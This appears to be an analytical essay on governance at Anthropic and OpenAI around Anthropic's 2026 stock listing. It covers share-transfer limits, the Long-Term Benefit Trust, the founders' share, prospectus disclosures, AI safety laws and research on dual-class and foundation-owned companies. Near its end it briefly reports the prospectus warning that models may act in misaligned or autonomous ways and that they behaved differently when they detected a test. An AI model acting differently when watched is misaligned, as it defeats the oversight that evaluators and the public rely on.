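A buyer who acquired nearly all of Anthropic's shares before the listing could have filled only three of the seven board seats, unless it used the failsafe to end the Trust. Holders of a little over 15% of the votes could reportedly have prevented the buyer from ending the Trust by refusing to sell.

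The danger was greater with the Series A shares, which Anthropic sold in an early funding round. For a time, separate approvals from the founders and two groups of preferred shareholders could replace the 85% vote in Anthropic's charter, and *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* shows that the Series A holders were one of those groups. Someone who quietly bought more than half of that series could have blocked this route, or joined the founders in using it. A transfer limit would have prevented that, but loops found that Anthropic also had to notify the Trust before a majority of the shares changed hands.

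A limit on selling shares adds less protection at OpenAI, because a buyer who gathered two thirds of the outside votes could remove some directors each year but never choose one.

Anthropic's choice of owners is good evidence that it relies more on share classes than on screening shareholders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, puts the two companies' combined stake at about 28%, worth more than $300 billion. Both sell AI that competes with Anthropic's, yet Anthropic let them buy shares and withheld only the votes. It would hardly have let them buy so much if it mainly feared competitors among its shareholders.

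The ban on forward contracts is also broader than it needs to be to preserve control. The original holder keeps the vote until the shares change hands, so a forward contract transfers only the profit or loss. The buyer might pay the seller to vote a certain way, but a rule against selling votes would deal with that and leave employees free to sell some of their financial risk.

### Security, securities law and the share price

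Keeping out foreign governments is a serious reason to limit transfers, even when the shares carry no votes. A state that owns a billion dollars of stock may get meetings with executives, and it can offer or withhold further money. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government body, can block foreign purchases that threaten national security, but its powers mostly don't cover small stakes that bring no control, board access or confidential technical information. That gives a company reason to check buyers' links to certain governments itself, but it doesn't explain why an engineer should need permission to sell to an American pension fund.

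Companies also have legal reasons to track their shareholders. American law restricts the resale of shares that a company has not registered with the SEC, and a private company with too many shareholders can be required to start reporting publicly. OpenAI warned that buyers and sellers could both be liable for an illegal transfer, and that the sale might have to be reversed.

Fraud was a problem by the spring of 2026. Garfinkle (2026) described people wiring hundreds of thousands of dollars to brokers without checking that the Anthropic shares they were buying existed. Anthropic's warnings presumably saved some buyers money. But the limits on selling shares probably made the fraud easier, because people who could not buy real shares were tempted by doubtful ones, and because the cap table was secret, which made it hard to check whether a seller owned any shares.

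Price is another reason to limit sales, though neither company mentioned it in its notice. A company that approves every sale can prevent an open market from forming and producing an independent estimate of what the shares are worth. A low price could embarrass the company just before it raises money. A high price makes new employees' stock options more expensive to exercise, because American tax rules tie the exercise price to the shares' value. These ordinary business motives would be just as strong at a company without a mission.

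### Leaders who pick their own shareholders

The argument that these limits protect managers is that the power to refuse a buyer lets leaders keep out sceptical funds and choose shareholders who already trust them. Existing investors also have reason to stay friendly, because the company decides who may take part in the next funding round. In late April 2026, according to Garfinkle, Anthropic gave investors 48 hours to say how large a block of shares they wanted. Investors competing on those terms are in a poor position to demand a board seat or ask awkward questions about safety.

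The argument that the limits protect managers has the same problem as the mission argument. If outside shareholders could not replace the board, keeping critics from buying shares protected leaders mainly from questions, lawsuits and bad publicity, and did little to protect them from dismissal.

But shareholders did get one important vote in 2026, when Anthropic asked them to approve the founders' share. The voters were largely employees and investors whom the company had admitted over the years. Outside investors who wanted the listing might well have approved the founders' share too. Still, this is the clearest case where restricting who could own shares could have helped entrench Anthropic's leaders, because they were asking for lasting control from voters the company had chosen.

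It also matters who inside the company gives consent. Anthropic required its board's approval, so the Trust's directors could have overruled the founders about a buyer whenever they had a majority. They lacked one for several months after Jay Kreps resigned, so Dario Amodei could usually have decided a tied vote on a sale, though there is no sign that he did. OpenAI asked for the company's written consent without specifying who grants it, which left managers more room to decide.

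### When employees may sell

Private companies often let staff sell shares in a company-run sale, called a tender offer. The company chooses the buyers, negotiates a price, sets the dates, and decides who may sell and how much. Employees with no other lawful way to sell can hold shares worth millions on paper but lack the cash to buy a house.

Managers can use this power without making a threat. Suppose an employee could sell $2 million of shares in the next sale, and thinks that criticising the company would raise her chance of being excluded by ten percentage points. Speaking out would then reduce her expected proceeds from that sale by $200,000, perhaps more than she would earn in several months. Her actual loss would be smaller because she would keep the shares if excluded, unless the price fell before she had another chance to sell.

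OpenAI once had more explicit powers of this kind. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's documents let it take back former employees' shares or block them from selling, and that it had pressed departing employees to promise not to criticise it. OpenAI apologised and released most of them from the promise. Anyone guarding the mission would want to hear from people who leave over safety concerns, so this use of transfer limits worked against the mission.

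A share sale can give leverage to someone without formal authority. The sale pending at OpenAI in November 2023 gave staff a reason to side with Sam Altman against the board that had dismissed him. A board that wants to be able to overrule a popular chief executive should be wary of large, occasional sales that depend on that executive staying. Regular sales with fixed rules on who may take part would give everyone less leverage while still letting the company screen buyers.

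### The sale of FTX's stake

In 2024 Anthropic had to find acceptable owners for a large block of its shares that it had not chosen to put on sale. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2021 and later collapsed. By early 2024 the stake was 7.84% of the company and worth about $1 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds*. FTX's administrators needed the money to repay its customers. They had tried to sell the stake in June 2023, but cryptonewz (2024) reports that the attempt failed after months of stalled checks by prospective buyers. ABI's *FTX Gets Bankruptcy Court Approval to Sell Shares in AI Startup Anthropic* reports that a judge approved a new sale in February 2024, after FTX compromised with customers who had objected.

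The shares were class B, which carried no votes, so Anthropic did not need to screen buyers to keep them from influencing the election of its directors.

Anthropic still ruled out Saudi Arabia. Its executives cited national security, according to a CNBC report relayed by The Block. PYMNTS's *FTX's Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors* adds that Dario and Daniela Amodei had the right to challenge potential investors, although they took no part in the fundraising talks. The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* calls this a right to reject them, which would be a stronger power. All of these accounts rely on CNBC's anonymous sources, so they count as one piece of evidence. It isn't public whether any Saudi fund had made an offer.

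The largest buyer was another foreign state's investment company. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* cites a court filing showing that ATIC Third International Investment Company, which is linked to the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala, agreed to pay nearly $500 million for 16 million shares. The trading firm Jane Street agreed to buy nearly $100 million worth, and Fidelity funds took more than $44 million. ATIC accounted for about 57% of the $884 million sale, which covered most of FTX's stake, so it bought at most 4.4% of Anthropic.

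The exclusion of Saudi Arabia fits the security argument, because the shares on offer carried no votes, which left little besides security to protect. It also shows how much discretion a company has when it cites security. Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi are both monarchies that invest heavily in technology abroad, and Anthropic may have had good grounds for treating them differently, but outsiders can't check those grounds. The case gives little support to the claim that leaders use transfer limits to avoid critics. Nobody has reported that the Amodeis turned away an investor for being too demanding, and large financial firms such as Fidelity can ask hard questions. But if the reports are right, two executives personally held the power to object, and nothing suggests they had to explain to anyone how they used it.

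### What changed when Anthropic listed

Anyone, including a competitor, a foreign government or a short-term trader, can now buy Anthropic's Class A shares on Nasdaq without the company's approval. If the mission had depended on keeping such buyers out, Anthropic would have had a strong reason not to list.

Most existing shares remain under lock-ups, which are agreements not to sell for a set time after a listing, meant to keep heavy selling from pushing down the price. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) takes the schedule from the final prospectus. Lock-ups covered about 15.5 billion shares, including those that employees and noteholders may receive later, nearly fourteen times as many as were sold in the listing. Up to 303 million shares can be sold from each of 15 December and 5 January, and up to 353 million more from each of 19 January and 2 February. Another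 1.7 billion follow shortly after the company reports its annual results.

Dina (2026), in *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*, reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, without waiting for those dates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) explains that the 10% cap applied to the combined holdings of staff, former staff and directors and officers other than the founders. This early release covered 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the listing price. As the remaining lock-ups end, managers will lose most of their power over when employees can sell, though they will still decide who gets new shares.

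Anthropic can still choose some of its owners by selling shares privately. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, notes that five of the seven companies that bought Class N shares alongside the listing already supplied it with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom, for example, bought about $1 billion of stock while supplying equipment and offering to finance Anthropic's payments for it. Such owners have no general voting rights, but their contracts give them rights over matters such as unpaid rent, which a limit on selling shares would not affect.

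The rule that Anthropic's Class N shares generally become voting shares when sold matters more for votes. The effect could be large, since about 5.64 billion Class N shares are outstanding, compared with about 7.73 billion Class A shares. The estimates below assume that the seven founders keep their 1.68 billion Class A shares.

| | Class A shares | Founders' part of Class A | Founders' total general vote |
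|---|---|---|---|
| After the listing | 7.73 billion | 22% | 61% |
| If Amazon sells its whole stake | 9.7 billion | 17% | 59% |
| If every Class N holder sells | 13.4 billion | 13% | 56% |

The founders keep a majority in every case, but they could lose their power to block the failsafe. If their special votes don't count, blocking it takes more than 15% of Class A. They have that much today but would not if every Class N holder sold. A single buyer of Amazon's stake would own about 20% of Class A and could block the failsafe, protecting the Trust from every other shareholder. Anthropic could have vetted that buyer under the old limits.

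So far control has not moved to outside shareholders. The Trust still elects four of the seven directors. Buyers in the listing got about 7% of the general vote, a portion that will shrink as employees' options and stock awards turn into shares. But this is an imperfect test of what the transfer limits did, because those limits protected Anthropic's leaders and ended at almost the same time that another protection for them began. Anthropic issued the founders' share just before the sale closed.

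Without the founders' share, Class A holders would likely have elected three directors, and outside investors might have won all three seats. The Trust would still have kept its four seats, and the founders' ordinary shares could still have blocked the failsafe for the time being. Transfer limits were therefore not what kept investors from taking over Anthropic's board.

Defenders of the limits can fairly reply that the test has barely begun, since most shares are still locked up and the first outside owners have held theirs for only weeks. The result will be clearer once the lock-ups have ended and some large Class N holders have sold. OpenAI will face the same test if it lists in 2027, because shares that trade on an exchange have to be freely transferable.

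## What outsiders can learn about a closed company, and what a listing changes

A listing lets anyone buy a company's shares and makes the company publish much of what it could keep secret before. Until late October 2026, outsiders had no access to audited accounts for Anthropic or to the agreement that governs the Trust. They can now read both, but they still don't have the votes to remove the company's leaders.

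### What a private company can keep to itself

A private company incorporated in Delaware files its charter with the state, and anyone can order a copy. When it raises money, it usually also sends the SEC a short public notice giving the amount and the names of its directors and top executives. It doesn't have to publish:

- its accounts
- the names of its shareholders, or how much each of them owns
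- what it pays its executives and directors
- its dealings with insiders, such as a loan to a founder or a contract with a director's other business
- the agreements that determine who controls it

American law can force a company with 2,000 or more holders of record to start reporting publicly even if it never lists.

Some people see a closed company's figures before any listing. Large investors usually negotiate for regular accounts, and a company that issues more than $10 million of shares to its staff within a year generally has to show them financial statements. Both groups normally promise to keep the information confidential.

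Outsiders have to estimate a closed company's finances. In the second quarter of 2026, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) used data on computing to estimate Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, at about 44%. A mistake would have been expensive, because the same analysis cut the company's fair value by 70% to 81% if the margin was below 35%. In September, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) still relied on court records, company statements and prediction markets because no public document contained audited figures.

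Leaks can mislead even when they are accurate. In late October Mowshowitz relayed a Bloomberg report that Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter, which would be a profit of about $1.8 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the accounts the company published a few days later showed an operating loss of $567 million. An adjusted figure leaves out costs that the company considers unusual. The loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme, which probably explains most of the gap.

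### How outsiders pieced together the Trust's rules

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted three public sources of information on the Trust. It relied on the account by Morley and colleagues, which mentioned the failsafe and some shareholders' right to sue the trustees. That account did not say how large a majority the failsafe required, or how many shares a group had to hold, and for how long, before it could sue.

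In October 2026, loops detected the secret voting agreement from two passing references in Anthropic's charter. One clause exempted the Trust's entry into the agreement from the rules on transfers, and another used the agreement's definition of "Founders". loops also supposed that an unpublished investors' rights agreement gave extra powers to the director chosen by preferred shareholders. loops asked Anthropic to publish the Trust and voting agreements, and guessed that the listing might make them public.

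The founders' extra votes became known only in August, when The Information reported them. On 22 October, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that executives had been presenting Anthropic's growth to public-market investors while the Trust's terms remained undisclosed.

Anthropic could have published its trust agreement years earlier. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, also depends on a non-charitable Delaware trust, and it publishes the full trust agreement with its amendments (Oversight Board, 2026). That trust doesn't choose Meta's directors, so its terms are less useful to a hostile investor. But there is little reason to keep a failsafe threshold from the public when the large shareholders who might use it can ask for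 it privately.

### What the filing revealed

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with its prospectus of 26 October, including the Trust agreement, the founders' agreement, the investors' rights agreement and the terms of directors' pay. Readers can check the Trust agreement for how large a majority the failsafe requires and whether the founders' votes count.

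Rijo lists a stockholders' agreement but no separate voting agreement. Start-ups normally end their voting agreements when they go public, so Anthropic's may no longer exist. If so, outsiders may never learn whether it limited the trustees' choice of directors, as loops suspected it might.

| Subject | While Anthropic was private | Since the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Company statements, leaks and estimates | Audited yearly accounts and unaudited quarterly ones |
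| Trust agreement | Secret | Public |
| Investors' rights agreement | Secret | Public |
| Voting agreement | Secret; known from references in the charter | Not among the exhibits Rijo lists |
| Founders' extra votes | Reported from unnamed sources | Described in the prospectus, with the founders' agreement attached |
| Financing deals with suppliers | Mostly secret | Public, without many prices and targets |
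| Trustees' discussions and votes | Secret | Secret |

Some of the exhibits bear directly on control. In two of them, charities that own Anthropic shares irrevocably give Dario Amodei the right to vote them. If the founders attach similar terms to their own gifts, giving away 80% of their shares will reduce their wealth but not their ordinary votes. Under another exhibit, an employee loses their Class E share if they go to work for a competitor.

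The financing agreements show how suppliers without votes can still press Anthropic to grow. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic reaching revenue targets, so it can withhold money if sales grow too slowly, whereas an outside investor can only complain. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for its chips. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if they are issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period".

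*Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company's first filing left its total computing commitments blank. *Anthropic IPO* (Bercea, 2026) puts the final figure at about $900.9 billion, or roughly 11 years of sales at October's rate of $81 billion a year. The commitments run for many years and sales are growing quickly, so Anthropic may well be able to afford them. Still, anyone judging whether the company could bear a long pause in releasing models needs that figure, and nobody outside the company had it before November.

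### What Anthropic still withholds

SEC rules let a company redact details from a contract it files if it treats them as private and considers them immaterial to investors. Anthropic used this rule to redact the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the amounts of computing capacity tied to Amazon's, and the price of its chips. The public therefore knows that Google's money depends on growth, but not how much growth it requires.

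A prospectus leaves out most of what someone assessing the Trust would want to know. Anthropic has to describe who the trustees are and what they can do, but not which directors they considered, what advice they gave about a model or whether they disagreed with management. The founders' lists of successors also remain confidential.

The trustees do have one regular place to speak. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to repeat every year, ends with two pages of commentary from the Trust. This improves on Delaware's requirement, which is only a statement to shareholders every two years. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith", but Anthropic chose the report's goals and judged its own progress towards them. The trustees' commentary would be more informative if it recorded a disagreement.

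OpenAI's draft prospectus is still confidential. If the company lists, it will have to publish the prospectus at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. Anthropic left exactly 15 days, filing publicly on 26 October and starting its roadshow on 10 November, and set the price eight days later. Investors therefore had 23 days to read the Trust agreement and decide whether to buy, with the structure already settled. Outsiders will probably have a similarly short time to study OpenAI's prospectus, although its agreement with California's attorney general has already made some of its rules public.

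### Better information without more votes

Listing also made Anthropic liable for mistakes in its prospectus. Securities fraud law already applied when the company was private, but a shareholder suing under it generally has to prove that someone intended to deceive investors or was reckless. Buyers of newly listed shares can sue over a materially misleading registration statement without proving either. The company has almost no defence, but directors and banks can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

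Directors and banks have good reason to check the offering document closely, because the possible damages are large. Anthropic and its founders sold about 1.127 billion shares at $83. If the price fell to $60 because a false statement came to light, buyers would lose up to $23 a share, or about $26 billion in total.

Buyers can recover under this liability rule only if the shares fall below $83, and Bercea notes that the first trade was at $111.50. They must also show that their shares came from the registered sale, a requirement the Supreme Court confirmed in 2023. Staff could sell existing shares from the first day of trading, so people who bought on the exchange may be unable to prove whether their shares did.

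Outside checks on the prospectus are also narrower than they look. Auditors examine the yearly accounts, not the company's claims about its models. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged the document's accuracy or adequacy. Only investors can recover losses under these rules, so if Anthropic misdescribed a danger and a model then injured someone who owned no shares, that person would have to sue on other grounds.

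The market price also shows outsiders what traders think of Anthropic, an opinion its leaders don't control. But traders mostly estimate future profits, so a danger to people outside the company might barely affect the price, and a risky early release could even raise it.

Besides these disclosures, accountability requires somebody who can act on them, and Class A holders cannot win any vote that the founders unite against. They can sell their shares, complain to the press or, if they meet the conditions, sue. Disclosure may still help people with other powers. The Trust's directors can use published accounts to check what executives tell them, and a regulator can compare what a company tells investors with what it says about safety.

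### The Nasdaq rules Anthropic may skip

Nasdaq ordinarily requires that independent directors make up most of a listed company's board, set its executives' pay and choose or recommend board candidates. A controlled company may skip all three rules. It must still have an audit committee of independent directors, and its independent directors must meet regularly without management. The audit committee must accept confidential complaints from employees, but this requirement covers only complaints about accounting and auditing.

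The only exemption Anthropic is known to use covers nominations, and it lets Daniela Amodei sit on the nominating committee. The company has less need of the exemption from having a majority of independent directors, because executives hold only two of the seven board seats. The other directors could form an independent majority if they have no disqualifying ties to the company. Companies must tell shareholders when they rely on an exemption, so shareholders can see if Anthropic later uses more.

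The exemptions make sense for a company with a majority owner, who can use their votes to protect their own investment without an exchange's help. They fit Anthropic less well because the Trust has the votes but no investment, and the exemption for nominations weakens its hold on one seat. Anthropic could avoid the second problem by voluntarily following the ordinary nomination rule.

### Scrutiny that doesn't depend on owning shares

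California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to large AI developers whether or not they are listed. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and avoid materially false statements about those risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*).

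These laws cover subjects that a prospectus may not. An attempted theft of a model, for example, might be too small to matter to investors but serious enough to report to California. The main weakness is that incident reports go to officials, and California exempts those reports from its public records law. The penalties are also small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

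Whistleblowers can tell officials what a company has left out. Federal law already lets employees of private companies report securities violations to the SEC, and a listing adds protection for staff who report fraud against shareholders. But a model can be dangerous without any fraud being committed. SB 53 helps fill this gap by protecting employees who assess or manage critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can deal with it.

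Lawsuits can expose far more. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI produced sworn testimony and internal documents about Sam Altman's dismissal that no disclosure rule for private or listed companies would have required. The public waited about two and a half years for them, and saw them only because a rich competitor was willing to pay for a trial. A settlement would have kept much of the evidence private.

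Outside evaluators can test a model before anyone sues and examine technical claims that neither an auditor nor a shareholder could assess. Anthropic has offered to let evaluators work inside the company. However, companies usually decide what evaluators may see and publish, so those who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. Illinois will require independent yearly audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This should make evaluators less dependent on an invitation.

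### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

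The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that the company had objected to how communication with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, was handled, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

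Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a rule about confidential information while telling an evaluator something it needed to know. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, how clear the policy was and whether OpenAI had enforced it against others. None of that is public, so the case is weak evidence that OpenAI punishes dissent. Whoever was right, employees who can't tell what the three did wrong may stop telling evaluators anything a manager hasn't approved.

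A listing would not have settled the matter, because listed companies must promptly report the departure of directors and a few top executives, but not of researchers. SB 53 might not have helped either, because it doesn't protect disclosures to an outside evaluator. The state attorneys general who oversee OpenAI's Foundation could ask for the investigation's findings but would not have to publish them.

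### Whether a listing makes a company more guarded

Going public may also make a company less candid. Lawyers start to review what executives write about risk, because a frank sentence about a dangerous model can become evidence in a lawsuit. Fortune predicted that the listing would put increasing pressure on Anthropic's governance (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A daily share price can push leaders towards profit even when no shareholder can remove them.

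Liability also gives companies a reason to disclose risks, since investors can sue over one that was left out. Companies usually compromise with a long list of broadly worded warnings. Rijo counted 18 risks in the summary of Anthropic's prospectus, including that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Such a list shows that the company has thought of a danger, but not how likely it is or which danger worries its leaders most.

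Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of playing down the danger in the document. He says the company mentions the possibility of human extinction only briefly and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering. He thinks it wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible to investors.

Anthropic openly warned in its IPO filing about AI systems acting on their own. The AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026), included this in its short summary of the risks, alongside the company's conflict with the Trump administration. Some of the warnings were specific. For example, Anthropic admitted that models had behaved differently when they detected a test.

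The best counterexample came five days after Mowshowitz's post. In its first amendment to the prospectus, two weeks before selling shares, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI, a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy that brings additional safety requirements. Anthropic may have disclosed this because it had a duty to keep the prospectus accurate. It might have announced the same thing as a private company, but it would have had more freedom over when and how.

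Mowshowitz is still probably right about the emphasis. A warning that AI may soon greatly speed up AI research is alarming to someone who knows the field, but an ordinary investor could read it as good news about productivity. His related claim that Anthropic understated its willingness to pay for safety also looks more plausible now that the company has delayed training its next model, less than two weeks after listing. None of this shows that the listing caused the caution. A researcher could test that by comparing how Anthropic described the same dangers in the reports published with its models before and after it began preparing to sell shares.

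## What other controlled companies show

Anthropic has had public shareholders for less than three weeks, and OpenAI has none yet. Other controlled companies have a much longer record. Some give their founders extra votes, while others give most of the votes to a foundation that chooses its own directors. Researchers have followed hundreds of these companies, though mostly to learn about profits and share prices.

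### How founder-controlled listings have performed

Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts American companies that went public with more than one class of shares, known as dual-class companies. In 2025, 37 of the 90 listings (41%) were dual-class, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 were dual-class. The count includes any company with two or more classes, so founders control fewer of these companies than the figures suggest.

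Ritter also calculated investors' returns over the three years after a listing, starting from the first day's closing price. The last two columns below show the average return minus that of the whole market, and minus that of companies with a similar size and price-to-book ratio.

| Listings, 1980–2024 | Number | Average three-year return | Against the market (points) | Against similar companies (points) |
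|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 | +18.6 |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 | −2.4 |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 | −12.1 |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 | −13.8 |

Dual-class technology companies beat single-class ones by 21 points when each is compared with similar companies. Outside technology, the gap is under two points. If extra votes alone improved companies, they should have helped more in other industries too.

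Timing probably explains some of the technology gap. Nearly half of the dual-class technology listings in Ritter's yearly counts took place from 2015 onwards, compared with only 7% of the single-class ones. About a fifth of the single-class companies went public in 1999 and 2000, just before technology shares crashed. Comparing each company with the market or with similar companies partly corrects for timing. A few huge successes can also pull up an average across 309 companies.

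Returns are also a poor measure of what founder control costs. If buyers expect a founder to waste money, they pay less for the shares at the start and may still earn a normal return. Anthropic belongs to another group with a worse record, very large listings. Early investors in these have on average made money on the first day and lost it over the next three years, according to Ritter's data in Currency's *Mind the expectation gap* (2026).

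### Why the advantage fades

To see what happens later, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, tried to match each of 695 American companies that listed with unequal votes between 1980 and 2019 to a similar single-class company. The match had to be in the same industry, have listed within two years of the dual-class company, and have between half and twice its assets. Where several companies qualified, they chose the one with the closest return on assets. They found matches for 563 companies and compared each pair by Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets.

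At the end of the first year, the dual-class companies had an average Q of 3.20, compared with 2.81 for their matches, so investors valued them about 14% more highly. The premium was gone after five years. From about the seventh year, the dual-class companies were worth less than their matches, and the gap settled at around 0.2. In two of three further tests, the discount appeared only after nine years or more.

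The early premium was larger at companies where a founder still had a top job, especially if the founder was relatively young. This fits the idea that extra votes protect a founder whose plans investors don't yet understand. The later losses were larger at companies where the gap between insiders' percentage of the votes and their percentage of the shares had widened more, as usually happens when founders sell low-vote stock.

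Anthropic won't go through that gradual change, because the gap between its founders' share of the vote and their ownership was wide from the start. The founders have about 61% of the general vote and 10% of the shares. After giving away 80% of their shares, they would have about 52% of the vote and 2% of the shares, so the gap would still be about 50 points.

### What this means for a sunset

A sunset provision ends special voting rights on a set date or after a set event. Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed letting shareholders vote on whether to extend founders' extra votes, and Cremers and colleagues think their own results support holding that vote seven years after listing. At Anthropic that would be in late 2033, but the founders' share has no such date.

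Founders rarely give up their votes voluntarily. Only about 20% of the dual-class companies ended the arrangement within ten years of listing, and companies became less likely to do so as they aged. This is because founders gain less from giving up control as their stakes shrink. If ending the founders' share raised Anthropic's value by 10%, or about $150 billion at the listing valuation, the founders would gain about $15 billion with their present 10% stake but only $3 billion with a 2% stake. They would lose control in either case.

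Critics of entrenchment can fairly use this study against a founders' share with no end date. It is a weaker argument against the Trust, which doesn't depend on a founder's vision that could become outdated. But Cremers and colleagues also cite research by Johnson, Karpoff and Yi on companies with one class of shares. Takeover defences, such as staggered elections that fill only part of the board each year, were associated with higher valuations for the first four years after listing and lower ones later. Anthropic will adopt staggered elections only when the founders' share ends, so it will gain this protection at an age when such defences tended to be associated with lower valuations.

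Defenders can fairly reply that if Anthropic gave up a profitable product for safety, its market value would fall, and the fall would appear in a study of Tobin's Q as a cost of founder control. A vote in 2033 would also give the decision to the investors the structure was meant to restrain. The valuation evidence can suggest when extra votes start to cost shareholders money, but ending them earlier or later might be better for the mission.

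### Strong founders get the terms they want

Founders can insist on extra votes only when investors are eager to own their companies. The early premium may therefore show only that sought-after companies are more able to adopt unequal votes. Cremers and colleagues acknowledge that most of their results fit this explanation too. Faster sales growth after listing would have justified the higher valuations, but they found no difference in growth between companies with and without unequal votes.

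Anthropic fits this explanation well. Its shares first traded at $111.50, a third above the offering price, so it could probably have sold them under almost any voting rules. Raising the money therefore doesn't show that investors thought the founders' share or the Trust was good for the company.

Selection can also explain why the premium faded, because companies with unusually high valuations tend to drift back towards the average. But that drift would only bring them down to the level of their matches, so it doesn't explain the later discount. The discount is therefore better evidence for the critics than the early premium is for the defenders.

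The discount could also arise from differences in which companies remain in the sample. Among companies with data on founders, 44% of those with a founder in a top job at listing survived for eight years, compared with 34% of the others. Buyers can take over a weak single-class company, which then leaves the comparison, while a weak dual-class company may stay in it because its founder refuses to sell. This would lower the dual-class average even if no founder had become worse at the job. Critics could reply that they object to founder control precisely because it can stop a weak company from being sold to people who would run it better.

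### Denmark's foundation-owned companies

A foundation can control a company for a century, long after its founder has left. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the brewer Carlsberg since 1882, and foundations like it control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies. Founders usually set them up towards the end of their lives, and the directors mostly choose their own successors. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) found that these directors earned a little over $13,000 a year on average and got no bonuses or share options. The state can remove them only for gross violations, which don't include running the business badly.

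Earlier studies found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark were about as profitable as others, even though people with so little to gain or fear might be expected to let their companies decline. Hansmann and Thomsen give three reasons for caution about this result. Foreign buyers often take over the most profitable investor-owned companies, which then drop out of the comparison. Foundation-owned companies may look efficient because they have little capital and invest only in their best projects. Smaller foundation-owned companies also tend to do worse than other companies, while larger ones do better.

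Hansmann and Thomsen then asked which foundations did best, using data from 2003 to 2008 on 110 foundations and their companies. They scored each foundation on six features, including whether it had its own office, whether outsiders owned some of the company and whether its charter had a general charitable purpose. The average return on assets was 5%, and each extra point was associated with a return about 1.1 percentage points higher.

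One of the six features was whether different people sat on the foundation's and the company's boards. Companies earned 6.4% on their assets when the boards shared no more than two directors, and 3.8% when they shared three or more. Results were best when some of the foundation's directors, but no more than a quarter, sat on both boards. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that one or two shared directors keep a foundation informed without leaving it to supervise itself.

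Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in that range. Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors, or 82%, also sit on the company's board, while none of Anthropic's trustees is a director. Danish companies with no overlap also had below-average returns, but they made up only 7% of the sample, perhaps eight companies. The warning for OpenAI is better supported because more than half of the sample had a large overlap.

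Hansmann and Thomsen doubt that separate boards caused the whole difference in returns. Profitable companies can more easily afford separate boards and offices, and when they compared each company only with itself over time, the effect was no longer statistically significant. That test was weak because boards rarely changed. In another test, a foundation's score in 1998 predicted its company's profits up to a decade later, but profits in 1998 didn't predict later profits or a better score, which suggests that differences in governance preceded differences in profits.

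Denmark's foundation-owned banks did much worse. After a 1988 change in the law, 17 savings associations became companies owned by foundations, and only six survived to 2009. The law required most of a foundation's directors to also sit on its bank's board. Some of the banks failed in the 2008 financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed weak supervision by the foundations. Parliament removed the requirement for shared directors in 2011.

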